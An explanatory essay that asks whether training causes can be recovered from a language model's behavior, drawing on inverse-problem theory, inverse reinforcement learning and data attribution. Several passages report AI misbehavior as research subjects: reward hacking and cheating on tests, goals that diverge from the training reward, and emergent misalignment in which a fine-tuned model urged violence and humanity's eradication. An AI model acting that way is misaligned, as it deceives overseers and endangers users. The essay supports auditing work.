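# Is recovering a model's training causes from its behavior an ill-posed inverse problem?

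## What is being asked, and what makes an inverse problem ill-posed

Training a language model turns text, rewards and chance into a large collection of numbers, the model's weights, which determine how the model responds to a prompt. When a model flatters its users, repeats private text or cheats on a coding test, developers and outside investigators often want to work out which part of training produced the behavior before deciding what to change. Mathematicians call this an inverse problem. *Introduction to Regularization and Learning Methods for Inverse Problems* (Bednarski and Roith, 2025) defines an inverse problem as the recovery of a quantity of interest from observed data, where a "forward process" links the two. In a CT scan, for example, the density of the tissue determines how much X-ray intensity reaches the detector, and the software has to recover the density from the intensities.

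Many inverse problems are ill-posed, meaning they are hard in a precise sense that goes back to the French mathematician Jacques Hadamard. Whether inferring a model's training causes from its behavior is ill-posed depends on what we count as a cause and what we can observe.

### From training to behavior

The forward map is the process that turns training causes into a model and its behavior. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents this process from end to end for a family of open models with 7 and 32 billion weights. In pretraining, the models first learned to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) over up to 5.9 trillion tokens of text. Midtraining then used 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering, and a further stage used another 50 or 100 billion tokens to extend the length of text the models can handle.

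Post-training came next. The team first trained the reasoning version with supervised fine-tuning, where the model imitates worked answers, and then with preference tuning, where it learns from pairs of better and worse answers. The last stage was reinforcement learning, where the model writes its own answers, a grader gives each one a numerical score called the reward, and the update makes high-scoring answers more likely.

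The team also made training choices that don't appear in any dataset. For the larger model, it ran midtraining twice in parallel and merged the results, and it ran each post-training stage several times with different settings. A released model's behavior therefore depends partly on how its developers chose among candidates, as well as on the data used to train the one they chose.

Chance enters training mainly through the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared ten training runs at each of five small model sizes (14 to 410 million weights), all on the same text with the same settings. For a given size, accuracy on multiple-choice tests was similar across seeds, except in two runs of the largest model where training error spiked suddenly. The models agreed less on individual answers. Agreement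 between seeds settled at a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, so two models with the same data and nearly the same score can disagree on many questions.

*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) tested how two sources of randomness, the starting weights and the data order, affect a model with 300 million weights. The final loss, a measure of prediction error, had a standard deviation of 0.0076 when only the starting weights varied, 0.0072 when only the data order varied, and 0.0082 when both did. These estimates are rough because each condition had only five runs. Still, varying either source alone produced most of the spread seen when both varied, so a difference between models cannot be neatly divided into a share due to each.

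Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Distributional Training Data Attribution* that a dataset determines a probability distribution over models, and that one training run is a single draw from it. Anyone who studies one released model is reasoning backwards from one draw.

### What counts as the cause

An investigator may want to recover the training data, the reward the developers used in training, or the goal the finished model now pursues. Developers who kept good records can look up the data and the reward. No training log contains the goal, because it is a property of the finished model rather than a fact about its past.

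A model's goal can differ from the reward it was trained on because reinforcement learning acts on behavior. The update makes high-scoring answers more likely, whatever motive lay behind them. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* points out that a model can score well whether it pursues reward for its own sake, follows a patchwork of context-dependent habits, or holds an almost arbitrary long-term aim.

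*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) gives an example. Suppose a model comes to believe that its grader favors Python list comprehensions over for-loops, and it starts writing comprehensions. It may be trying to satisfy the grader, or it may have inferred that users also want comprehensions and be trying to serve them. Nobody can tell these motives apart while the grader and users want the same thing. But according to *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, near-identical behavior in training can correspond to radically different outcomes once the model is in use.

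The word "cause" is ambiguous in another way. A historical cause is something the developers used in training, whether or not it affected the model's behavior. A counterfactual cause is a part of training whose removal or change would have changed the behavior. Suppose two documents in the training data state the same obscure fact, and either one is enough for the model to learn it. Both are historical causes, but the model would still learn the fact if either one were removed, so neither document alone is a counterfactual cause, although the pair is.

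A behavior is overdetermined when several causes are each sufficient to produce it, so removing any one of them does not change it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes the same structure inside trained networks, where disabling one component can leave the behavior intact because redundant pathways compensate.

The counterfactual notion has an exact form. Mlodozeniec and colleagues write the classical influence of a training example z on a measurement m as

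Inf(z) = m(θ(D)) − m(θ(D without z)).

Here D is the dataset, θ(D) denotes the weights from training on D, and m could be the model's error on some test question. By this formula, each of the two duplicate documents has an influence of about zero.

The formula also assumes that a dataset leads to one model, which the seed experiments contradict. Mlodozeniec and colleagues therefore compare the whole distribution of outcomes with z to the distribution without it. Which example mattered most then depends on how the distributions are compared, and more than one answer can be defensible. Even in a toy regression task with a single input variable, removing one example shifted the average prediction most, while removing another changed the distribution most because it made predictions far more scattered.

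Answering a historical question requires searching the records, while answering a counterfactual one requires retraining the model or estimating what retraining would do. Influence functions, for instance, make such estimates from gradients and curvature. The two kinds of question are easy to confuse. For example, the Olmo 3 release lets anyone trace the model's written reasoning back to its training data. A matching passage shows that the text was in the data, but not whether the model would have reasoned the same way without it.

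### What an observer may hold

An investigator with the least access can only send prompts and read sampled answers. Each answer is a draw from the model's probabilities, so any estimate of those probabilities has sampling error. Seeing the output probabilities directly removes that error, but only for the prompts the investigator tries.

An investigator who has the weights can also compute gradients, inspect internal activity and fine-tune copies. Checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training, show when a behavior appeared; van der Wal and colleagues provide 154 for each run. An investigator with the most access has full records of the data, its order, the code and the random seeds, along with enough computing power to change a single ingredient, train again and compare the results.

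That last step is expensive. Ettinger and colleagues estimate that training their 32-billion-weight reasoning model took about 56 days on 1,024 processors, which would cost $2.75 million at $2 per processor-hour. Pretraining and the two stages after it took about 47 days, and post-training took about nine. Testing a counterfactual about the reward is therefore much cheaper than testing one about a pretraining document, which requires a new run from the start. Several more runs are needed if the effect has to be distinguished from variation between seeds.

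Most observers have access to much less. Open-weight releases such as Qwen 3 include the final weights but not the pretraining data, and the 32-billion-weight version has no public base model against which to measure what post-training changed. This missing information can mislead people about the effect of rewards. Ettinger and colleagues describe a case where the midtraining data contained the test questions, and training with a spurious reward worked as well as training with the true one. An observer who saw only the improved scores would have credited the reward for an improvement that came from the data.

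### Hadamard's three conditions

Call the unknown cause x, the observation b and the forward map A, so that A(x) = b. The inverse problem is to find x from b. It is well-posed if it meets three conditions:

- a solution exists for every possible observation;
- the solution is unique;
- the solution changes continuously with the observation, so that one can keep the error in x as small as one likes by making the error in b small enough.

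A problem that fails any of these is ill-posed. The conditions are named after Hadamard, though Almasy (2009), in *Inverse Problems in Classical and Quantum Physics*, traces existence and uniqueness to a 1902 paper, the emphasis on continuity to Hadamard's 1923 work, and the first complete statement to Richard Courant.

Hadamard's own example of a failure uses Laplace's equation, which describes electric potential in empty space. The problem is to extend a solution outward from its values along a line. If those values form a ripple of height 1/n, the ripple at distance y from the line has height cosh(ny)/n, and cosh grows exponentially. For n = 20, a ripple of height 0.05 grows to about 12 million at distance 1. A measurement error of that shape, even one too small to notice, would therefore make the solution useless.

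Hadamard took this as a reason to distrust such problems and held that any problem corresponding to a physical one must be well-posed. That view did not last, and the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Ill-posed problems* lists many practical counterexamples, including the inverse problem in gravimetry, which is to infer what lies underground from measurements of gravity.

Existence is the least troubling condition for training causes, because some training did produce the model. A search finds no cause only when the investigator's list of candidates omits the true one or noise has distorted the observations.

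Non-uniqueness is more serious, because several causes fit the observations equally well and greater precision does not help. Bednarski and Roith give the example of coherent diffraction imaging, a technique for imaging very small objects in which the detector records only the intensity of a scattered wave. Shifting the object sideways leaves the intensities unchanged, so its original position cannot be recovered from them, however good the detector is. Causes that cannot be distinguished by any observation of the given kind form an equivalence class. Without further assumptions, one can learn at most which class contains the true cause.

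An inverse problem can have a unique answer and still be unstable, meaning that a small error in the observations produces a large error in the inferred cause. *Data-driven approaches to inverse problems* (2025) shows why this happens in linear problems. Inverting noisy data returns the true cause plus the inverted noise, which can be much larger than the true cause.

Some inverse problems about language models can be solved exactly. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) proved that different prompts lead to different internal states, and gave an efficient method for recovering the exact prompt from those states. Earlier attempts to recover prompts from output probabilities had no such guarantee. The result does not carry over to training data, but it shows that we should not assume everything inside a large network is unrecoverable.

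### Two sources and two tests

Suppose a behavior depends on two data sources with unknown strengths x1 and x2. One test measures x1 + x2 and another measures x1 + 1.01·x2. Subtracting the first measurement from the second leaves 0.01·x2, so we can solve for x2 and then x1.

If the readings are 2 and 2.01, the strengths are (1, 1). If they are 2 and 2.02, the strengths are (0, 2). Changing one reading by half a percent reduces the first source's strength to zero and doubles the second's.

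If both tests had measured x1 + x2, the solution would not have been unique. Readings of 2 and 2 would fit (1, 1), (0, 2) and every other pair that adds up to 2. The actual tests differ slightly, which makes the solution unique, and the singular values measure how close the problem still is to non-uniqueness. They are the sizes of the largest and smallest changes in the readings that a change of size 1 in the two strengths can produce, where size is the square root of the sum of squares. Here they are about 2.005, when both strengths rise together, and about 0.005, when one rises and the other falls by nearly the same amount.

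Solving backwards means dividing by these singular values, so an error in the readings can grow by a factor of 1/0.005, or about 200. The condition number is the ratio of the largest singular value to the smallest, about 402 here, and it limits how much a relative error can grow.

Strictly speaking, the example is well-posed because a solution exists, is unique and varies continuously with the readings. Bednarski and Roith call such a problem ill-conditioned. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics counts ill-conditioned systems as ill-posed, and *Toward Well-Posed Problems in the Social Sciences* (2026) describes them as ill-posed in practice. The label makes little difference to someone with noisy readings.

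Asking for more detail tends to make the answer less reliable. When Bednarski and Roith recover a signal at N points from its running totals, an error can be magnified by a factor of more than N − 1. This worst-case factor is more than 9 for ten points and more than 999 for a thousand.

The usual remedy is regularization, an added assumption or penalty that selects one stable answer among those the data allow. D. L. Phillips and the Soviet mathematician Andrey Tikhonov developed the best-known version in the early 1960s, as the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Tikhonov-Phillips regularization* recounts; the name comes from Tikhonov (1963), in *On the solution of ill-posed problems and the method of regularization*. Instead of demanding an exact fit to readings b1 and b2, one picks the strengths that minimize

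(x1 + x2 − b1)² + (x1 + 1.01·x2 − b2)² + α(x1² + x2²).

The first two terms measure the misfit, the last penalizes large strengths, and α sets the weight of that penalty. The instability comes back if α is too small, and the penalty smooths away real information if α is too large.

With α = 0.01, readings of 2 and 2.01 give about (0.995, 1.000), and readings of 2 and 2.02 give about (0.995, 1.005) instead of (0, 2). The half-percent change in the second reading, which used to change the answer greatly, now moves it by about 0.005. The penalty adds α to the square of each singular value before the division. This barely changes the larger square, about 4.02, but raises the smaller one from 0.000025 to about 0.01.

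A stable answer can still be wrong, because different true strengths can produce the same readings when there is measurement error. The regularized answer, (0.995, 1.005), is nearly right if the true strengths were (1, 1) and the second reading was off by 0.01. But if the true strengths were (0, 2) and both readings were exact, an investigator who trusts that answer will attribute the effect about equally to the two sources when the second produced all of it.

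The solution chosen depends on the assumption built into the penalty. Bednarski and Roith show that, for normally distributed noise, Tikhonov's penalty amounts to a prior belief that the unknown lies near some chosen point. The penalty above is centered on (0, 0), so among pairs with the same sum it is smallest for the even split. If it is centered on (0, 2) instead, with the same α, readings of 2 and 2.01, which (1, 1) fits exactly, give about (0, 1.995). Someone who already suspected the second source would take this result as confirmation.

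In every answer above, exact or regularized, x1 + x2 lies within 0.005 of 2. The two tests give a good estimate of the sources' combined strength but a poor estimate of how it is split between them.

### Four possible answers

Well-posedness belongs to a question taken together with its observations and assumptions. The formal definition in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics refers to a pair of spaces, one of possible solutions and one of possible observations, and a problem can go from ill-posed to well-posed when either changes. For training causes, that leaves four answers to consider:

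1. Behavior does not determine the causes, because different data, rewards or goals can produce the same behavior.
2. Behavior does determine the causes once one adds sound assumptions about how training works or how an agent acts on its reward.
3. The full cause may be out of reach, but a narrower question, like the one about the total in the example, has a stable answer.
4. The difficulty comes from seeing only outputs, and an investigator with weights, checkpoints or training records can overcome it.

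## The view that behavior cannot fix the reward

The clearest support for the first answer comes from the study of rewards, where mathematicians have proved limits on what can be inferred from behavior. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from an agent's behavior, assuming that the agent pursues that reward. Even when training does produce an agent that pursues the developers' reward, many other rewards would lead to exactly the same behavior.

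### Potential shaping

The theory describes an agent's situation as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and transition probabilities, the chances of reaching each next state given the current state and action. A reward function R(s, a, s′) assigns a number to each step from state s to state s′ by action a. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less by multiplying a reward t steps away by γ^t.

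A policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and an optimal policy maximizes the expected discounted total reward. A language model is a policy if the state is the text so far and the action is the next token.

Ng, Harada and Russell introduced potential shaping in 1999 as a way to change the reward without changing which policies are optimal. Choose any function Φ that assigns a number, the potential, to each state, with 0 for states where the process ends. Then replace R with

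R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The agent loses the potential of the state it leaves and gains the discounted potential of the state it enters. Over a sequence of steps, each gain cancels the next loss, leaving only the potential of the starting state, which the agent cannot change.

Suppose there are three states, A, B and C. From A the agent can wait or go to B, and from B it can wait or go to C. The process ends at C. The discount factor is 0.9, and the only reward is 1 for the step from B to C. Suppose also that B has a potential of 5 and the other two states have a potential of 0.

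| Step | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Wait at A | 0 | 0 |
| A to B | 0 | 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 |
| Wait at B | 0 | 0.9 × 5 − 5 = −0.5 |
| B to C | 1 | 1 − 5 = −4 |

The shaped reward has the same best policy as the original, though it looks like the reward of an agent that likes reaching B and dislikes going on to C. At B, going on is still best, with a return of −4, compared with −0.5 + 0.9 × (−4) = −4.1 for waiting one step first and −5 for waiting forever. From A, the route through B to C has a return of 4.5 + 0.9 × (−4) = 0.9, the same as under the original reward, while waiting at A has a return of 0. Someone who watches the agent walk from A to C cannot tell which of the two rewards it has.

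### How much one environment leaves open

In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021), Cao, Cohen and Szpruch trace the observation that inverse reinforcement learning is ill-posed to Russell's *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments* (1998). One reason it is ill-posed is that a constant reward makes every policy optimal, and so fits anything an agent does.

Ng and Russell then described all the rewards for which a given policy is optimal, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the theorem for rewards that depend only on the state. A reward R fits the policy π exactly when, for every action a,

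(Pπ − Pa)(I − γPπ)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

Here Pπ and Pa are the matrices of transition probabilities when the agent follows π and when it always takes action a, and I is the identity matrix. The factor (I − γPπ)⁻¹ turns rewards into long-run values. Each inequality therefore means that the policy's choice leads to next states that are, on average, at least as valuable as those that a leads to. The rewards that satisfy these inequalities form a region rather than a single point.

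An optimal agent's choices show only which action is best. An agent that sometimes takes worse actions gives away more, provided it takes them less often the worse they are. The standard model is the entropy-regularized agent, which receives a bonus for randomness in its choices, weighted by a number λ. Its policy is

π(a|s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/λ),

where Q(s, a) is the long-run value of taking action a in state s and V(s) is the value of the state itself. The ratio of two action probabilities now shows how much better one action is than the other.

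This still does not determine the reward. Cao and colleagues proved that for any such policy, and for any function v one cares to choose, exactly one reward makes the policy optimal with v as its value function:

f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)],

where E is the average over next states. Behavior puts no limit on v. Two rewards therefore produce the same policy if and only if they differ by a state-dependent potential, so behavior in one environment fixes the reward up to such a potential and no further.

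Counting unknowns also shows that behavior cannot fix the reward. With n states and k actions, there are n × k rewards to find. The action probabilities in each state add up to 1, so the policy supplies only n × (k − 1) independent numbers. With 1,000 states and 10 actions, an observer has to work out 10,000 rewards from 9,000 numbers.

Setting v to zero gives the reward λ log π(a|s), which is higher for actions the agent is already more likely to take. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) proves that searching among rewards of this form is equivalent to fitting the policy directly to the data. Any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability can be rewritten as such a reward. So a reward that reproduces an agent's behavior is not, on its own, evidence that the agent pursues that reward.

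Economists knew that behavior cannot fix the reward long before Cao and colleagues stated it for reinforcement learning. Starting in the 1980s, John Rust and others modeled how people make a series of choices when the analyst cannot see everything that affects their payoffs. In *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, Kang (2026) shows that the standard version of this model predicts the same behavior as the entropy-regularized agent, and credits Magnac and Thesmar with proving this ambiguity in 2002.

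Economists usually address this by fixing the payoff of one action in every state in advance. In Rust's study of when to replace bus engines, that action was replacement, and the analyst put its cost into the model. In the example above, knowing that waiting has a payoff of 0 would rule out the shaped reward, which assigns −0.5 to waiting at B. But the analyst would have to learn this from something other than the agent's behavior.

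### What each kind of data leaves open

An observer may have more information than a policy alone. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) worked out which changes to the reward cannot be detected from several kinds of data, even when the data is unlimited.

Besides potential shaping, they define two other kinds of change. Redistribution moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the expected reward the same, and it can assign any reward to steps that never happen. An optimality-preserving change keeps the same actions optimal in every state but may alter how bad the other actions are.

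| What the observer sees | Changes that remain invisible |
|---|---|
| The policy of an entropy-regularized agent | Potential shaping and redistribution |
| Every optimal action in each state | Any optimality-preserving change |
| The exact total reward of each complete path | Potential shaping with zero potential at the start, and any change to unreachable steps |
| Noisy comparisons of complete paths | Potential shaping with equal potential at every starting state, and any change to unreachable steps |
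| Noisy comparisons of parts of paths | Changes to impossible steps only |

In the last two rows, the judge's mistakes help identify the reward. Choices without mistakes reveal only how the paths rank. If the judge makes more mistakes when two paths are close in value, the error rate also shows how far apart they are, as long as the mistakes follow the assumed formula exactly.

Comparing paths is a good way to learn what a person values, because the person can judge them. To learn which reward a model pursues, the model itself would have to judge the paths, and its answers would have to reflect the reward it acts on.

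### A new route from A to C

Most of this ambiguity is harmless if the goal is only to find an optimal policy for the same environment, but it becomes a problem when the environment changes.

Suppose a direct route opens from A to C, and the final reward belongs to entering C from anywhere, not just to the step from B to C. The agent's earlier behavior couldn't show which, because it could enter C only from B. Under the original reward, the direct route is worth 1 and the route through B is worth 0.9, so the agent should go directly. Under the shaped reward, the direct route is worth −4 and the route through B is still worth 0.9, so the agent should go through B. The two rewards now lead to different routes, though no observation in the old environment could have separated them.

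If the reward is instead given for the step from B to C, and the new step has no reward, both rewards still favor the route through B. The old observations fit this interpretation equally well.

Skalse and colleagues proved that this problem arises more generally. If an action's consequences differ between the old environment and the new one, then for any number you choose, some reward that fits the old behavior perfectly gives the action that expected reward in the new environment. The proof needs rewards that can depend on the state the agent enters, as in the example, so it does not cover narrower kinds of reward, such as those that depend only on the current state and action.

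### Separating the reward from irrationality

So far the observer has known the behavioral model, the rule that links an agent's reward to what it does. People forget things, put things off and misjudge the odds, so anyone who infers rewards from human behavior has to work out the rule as well. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue that behavior cannot determine both the reward and the rule.

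A planner is a function p that turns a reward R into a policy. The observer knows the agent's policy π perfectly and looks for a planner and a reward with p(R) = π. Every reward can satisfy this equation, because one possible planner produces π whatever reward it is given. For example, an agent that walks from A through B to C may want to reach C and plan well, may want to avoid C and plan as badly as possible, or may want nothing and follow a routine.

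A planner that minimizes the reward −R behaves exactly like one that maximizes R in every environment, so watching the agent in more environments does not reveal which of the two it is.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue in three steps against an obvious response, which is to prefer the simplest explanation. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs the planner and the reward.

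1. Applying p to R gives the policy, and this takes only a short extra instruction. No pair that fits can therefore be much simpler than the policy itself.
2. Short instructions also turn the policy into pairs that explain nothing. One combines a reward of zero with a planner that always outputs π. Another combines a planner that takes the highest immediate reward with a reward of 1 for whatever π does and 0 for everything else. These pairs are about as simple as any pair can be.
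3. Reversing the sign of both the planner and the reward takes one more short instruction. So if the true pair has reward R, a pair with reward −R is about equally simple.

They also argue that the true pair is considerably more complex than the empty ones, because it has to contain the strength of every bias in every situation. For instance, irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine, a difference the true pair would have to include. This part of their case is a conjecture, but the result about reversed signs does not depend on it. That result alone means an observer cannot use a preference for simplicity to determine whether the agent wants something or wants to avoid it.

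Complexity also depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the true pair has the shortest program. Such a language would have the answer built in, so it seems fair that the theorems apply only to languages in which operations such as reversing a sign have short programs.

One reply is that observers can learn biases or assume them, and researchers have had some success with both. Armstrong and Mindermann describe work by Evans and colleagues that infers a person's preferences together with biases such as short-sighted planning. They also describe a method that starts from a nearly rational planner and adjusts it to fit a systematically irrational agent. Observers could also learn the planner first, on tasks where the reward is known, and then use it where the reward is unknown.

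Such work has had mixed results. Skalse and Abate (2024) review it in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They report that Shah and colleagues learned the planner and the reward in separate steps and met significant practical difficulties. They also report that Chan and colleagues found large errors in the inferred reward when the behavioral model was wrong, and smaller errors as the model improved.

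This reply shows that the problem is manageable when the observer has good outside knowledge, which Armstrong and Mindermann accept. Each method adds an assumption that the observed behavior cannot supply: a list of possible biases, a limit on how irrational the agent is, or the claim that it plans the same way on every task. People routinely make assumptions like these about each other and often reach the same conclusions. We have less reason to trust them when the agent is a language model, because its mistakes may not resemble human ones.

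### Small errors in the behavioral model

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, ask how wrong the inferred reward can be when the observer's behavioral model is nearly right. They measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, after removing differences that come only from potential shaping, redistribution or scale. The distance is 0 when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order. It is 1 between a reward and its negative, unless all policies do equally well under that reward.

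The first result concerns small errors in the observed policy. In any behavioral model where the policy varies continuously with the reward, two policies can be as close as you like while the rewards that produce them are almost opposite.

Suppose the agent in the example picks each action with probability proportional to the exponential of that action's optimal long-run value. The agent at B then goes on to C with probability 50.0025% if that step has a reward of 0.001, and 49.975% if it has a reward of −0.001. An observer would need more than ten million choices to tell these two cases apart reliably. Ruling out small rewards does not solve the problem, because a reward function with large values can consist almost entirely of potential shaping, leaving only a small part that affects behavior.

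The second result concerns the discount factor. Suppose an optimal agent has the original reward of 1 for the step from B to C and a discount factor of 0.9, but the observer believes the discount factor is 0.91. With a potential of 100 at B, the observer might infer a reward of 91 for going from A to B, −9 for waiting at B and −99 for going on to C. At a discount factor of 0.91, this fits the agent's route, because waiting at B forever would give a total of −100, which is worse than the −99 for going on to C. At the agent's real discount factor of 0.9, waiting forever gives −90, so an agent optimizing the inferred reward would stay at B and never reach C.

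Skalse and Abate proved that this can happen however small the error in the discount factor is, except in environments where actions don't affect what happens next. In all other environments, the inferred reward can't be guaranteed to be within any distance smaller than 0.5 of the true reward. The same holds for small errors in the transition probabilities.

Their longer paper shows that the danger remains even when the behavioral model is correct. If someone infers a reward under one discount factor and uses it under a slightly different one, rewards that fit the behavior equally well can be as far apart as the scale allows. But an error in λ is harmless because it only rescales the reward.

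So the inferred reward can be unstable as well as non-unique, but these theorems describe the worst case. Rewards of 91, −9 and −99 are a strange explanation for a walk from A to C, and an observer who preferred rewards close to zero would reject them.

Skalse and Abate acknowledge that limiting the set of candidate rewards may remove some of the worst cases, provided the true reward stays in the set. Such a limit is a form of regularization, though, so the answer may be stable but wrong. They also acknowledge that a more probabilistic analysis might give milder results. Chan and colleagues found that better behavioral models gave smaller errors, which also suggests that typical cases are less severe than the worst ones.

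### Watching the agent in several environments

The route from A to C would help someone who is still trying to infer the reward, though it caused trouble for someone who had already inferred one. An agent with the original reward would take the direct route and an agent with the shaped reward would go through B, so watching the agent choose would show which of the two rewards it has.

Changing the discount factor can also make the two rewards produce different behavior. At 0.5, under the shaped reward, waiting at B forever gives a return of −1 and going on to C gives −4, so the agent would stay at B. Under the original reward, it would still go on to C.

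Amin and Singh turned this idea into a method for an experimenter who can set the transition probabilities freely. They assume the agent is optimal and its reward depends only on the state. The experimenter first finds the best and worst states with a knockout tournament, in which the agent can stay in its current state or move to another. Each round can test half as many pairs as there are states, so the number of rounds grows logarithmically with the number of states.

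The experimenter then finds where every other state falls between these two. In each state, the agent chooses between staying there and taking a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best state otherwise. If the agent prefers the gamble, the experimenter raises α in the next round, and if it prefers to stay, the experimenter lowers α. The α at which the agent is indifferent gives the value of the state. With 1,000 states and a precision of 0.001, the procedure takes about 30 environments. It recovers the reward up to a constant and a choice of units, neither of which affects what an optimal agent does.

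Few experimenters have that much control, so Amin and Singh also simulated a 10-by-10 grid in which the experimenter could only build walls. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. On average, even the best single-maze method misjudged the reward of at least one square by more than 5. They also gave a procedure that picks each new maze to rule out as many of the remaining candidate rewards as possible, and proved that it needs only slightly more mazes than the best possible strategy.

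Cao and colleagues need only two environments, because an entropy-regularized agent gives away more in each one. They consider two agents with the same reward but different discount factors or transition probabilities. A false reward can survive both sets of observations only if one potential hides it in the first environment and another hides it in the second. To rule this out, they require that the equation

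w(s) − γE[w(s′)] = w̃(s) − γ̃Ẽ[w̃(s′)]

holds for all states and actions only when at least one of the functions w and w̃ is constant. The symbols with a tilde refer to the second environment. When the two environments meet this condition, either a single reward fits both sets of behavior, up to an added constant, or none does. The second outcome is useful as well, because it shows that one of the assumptions is false.

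Cao and colleagues point out that the answer's stability depends on the singular values of this system of equations, particularly the ratio of the largest to the second smallest (the smallest is always zero, because adding a constant to the reward never affects behavior). Two nearly identical environments therefore cause the same problem as the two nearly identical tests in the earlier example.

These results overcome the objection from potential shaping, at least for an observer who can vary the environment enough. Armstrong and Mindermann's objection still stands, because both methods assume that the agent is optimal or nearly so. Both methods also need the right discount factors and transition probabilities, and Skalse and Abate found that inference is fragile to errors in these.

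### What an auditor of a language model would need

An auditor applying these theorems to a language model would first need environments with different transition probabilities. New prompts do not provide them, because adding a token to a text always gives the same longer text, so a new prompt is only a new starting state in the same environment. The auditor would have to give the model tasks in which its actions have consequences, such as running commands in a simulated office, and then vary what each command does.

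Using two discount factors instead would be harder, because the discount factor belongs to the agent rather than to the environment. The auditor would probably need a second model with the same reward and a different discount factor. Methods that reconstruct rewards for language models avoid some of these requirements by using other information, such as a reference model.

The model would also have to understand each change and plan around it, while still pursuing the same reward. If it kept using a command out of habit after the command stopped working, the auditor would calculate a reward that counted the habit as a preference. Telling the model the rules of each environment would help, but the auditor would still need evidence that the model had used them.

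The auditor also needs a good estimate of the policy. Cao and colleagues assume that the observer sees every action in every state many times, but long texts and office tasks almost never repeat exactly. Access to output probabilities would help only at the states the auditor visits. To cover the rest, the auditor would have to group states by a few features, such as whether a test has passed or whether a supervisor is watching. The inferred reward could then depend only on the features the auditor thought to include.

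Finally, the auditor would need some reason to believe the behavioral model. In practice, the auditor could test it by inferring the reward from two environments and using that reward to predict what the model does in a third. A wrong prediction would show that an assumption had failed or that the estimate was too noisy. A correct prediction would support the reward and the behavioral model together, but the opposite reward, paired with a planner that minimizes it, would predict the same behavior.

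## The view that behavior cannot fix the training data

Different datasets can produce the same behavior, just as different rewards can. Most of the evidence is experimental, but the simplest case can be shown with arithmetic alone.

### Copies, groups and Shapley values

As the earlier example showed, two documents that state the same fact each score zero as counterfactual causes. *Constraint-Data-Value-Maximization* (2026) finds the same pattern in a small classification problem. Most of the training points in that problem belong to clusters, and only the one point without neighbors has a nonzero score.

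Removing both documents together solves this problem if the investigator knows which documents form the group. Exact copies are easy to find, but a paraphrase or a translation may teach the same fact, and if one of those stays in the data, the removed group still scores zero. Nobody can test every possible group, because even 30 documents form more than a billion groups.

The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, avoids having to choose a group. One adds the training examples one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the change each example makes when it joins:

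Shapley(z) = average over all orders of [v(S with z) − v(S)].

Here S is the set of examples that come before z, and v(S) is the strength of the behavior after training on S. With two copies, only the first makes a difference. Each copy comes first in half of the orders, so each gets half the credit. *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?* (2026) proves that, in general, m interchangeable examples with a joint worth of ρ get ρ/m each. A thousand copies would each get a thousandth of the credit, so an investigator who looked only at the highest scores could miss the most heavily repeated cause.

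Dividing credit by the Shapley value means accepting four axioms. According to *Data Banzhaf* (2022), it is the only score that satisfies all four, and relaxing them allows a family of other scores. One axiom gives equal credit to interchangeable examples. *Towards Data Valuation via Asymmetric Data Shapley* (2024) objects that someone who copies a dataset would then take half the credit from its creators. Calculating the Shapley value also requires the result of training on every subset of the data, and *Local Shapley* (2026) notes that exact computation is intractable in general.

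Even exact Shapley values do not determine the causal structure. Suppose a behavior appears only if the model sees both of two documents. Each document completes the pair in half of the orders in which the two can be added, so each gets half the credit. They would also split the credit equally if either document alone were enough. Yet deleting one document would remove the behavior in the first case and change nothing in the second.

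### Emergent misalignment

Copies at least resemble each other in meaning, but in emergent misalignment, where narrow fine-tuning leads to broad misbehavior, datasets with little in common have similar effects. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Betley and colleagues discovered this effect by fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on insecure code alone. When asked about other things, the model suggested violence as a way to make quick cash and argued for eradicating humanity.

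Researchers have since produced the effect with incorrect advice in many fields, with examples of cheating on harmless tasks, and even with data that contains nothing harmful. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, tested two harmless datasets, one of unusual aesthetic preferences and one of scatological preferences. They sampled 150 answers to each of eight questions and counted how many of the coherent answers a judge model rated as misaligned.

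| Fine-tuning data | Misaligned share of coherent answers |
|---|---|
| Aesthetic preferences | 54 of 918 (5.88%) |
| Scatological preferences | 47 of 1,039 (4.52%) |
| Deliberately misaligned code, from an earlier study | 4.01% |

Sampling error could account for the gap between the first two rows, and the third comes from separate work, so the order of the three means little. Someone who knew only that a model gave misaligned answers about 5% of the time could not tell which of these datasets had caused them.

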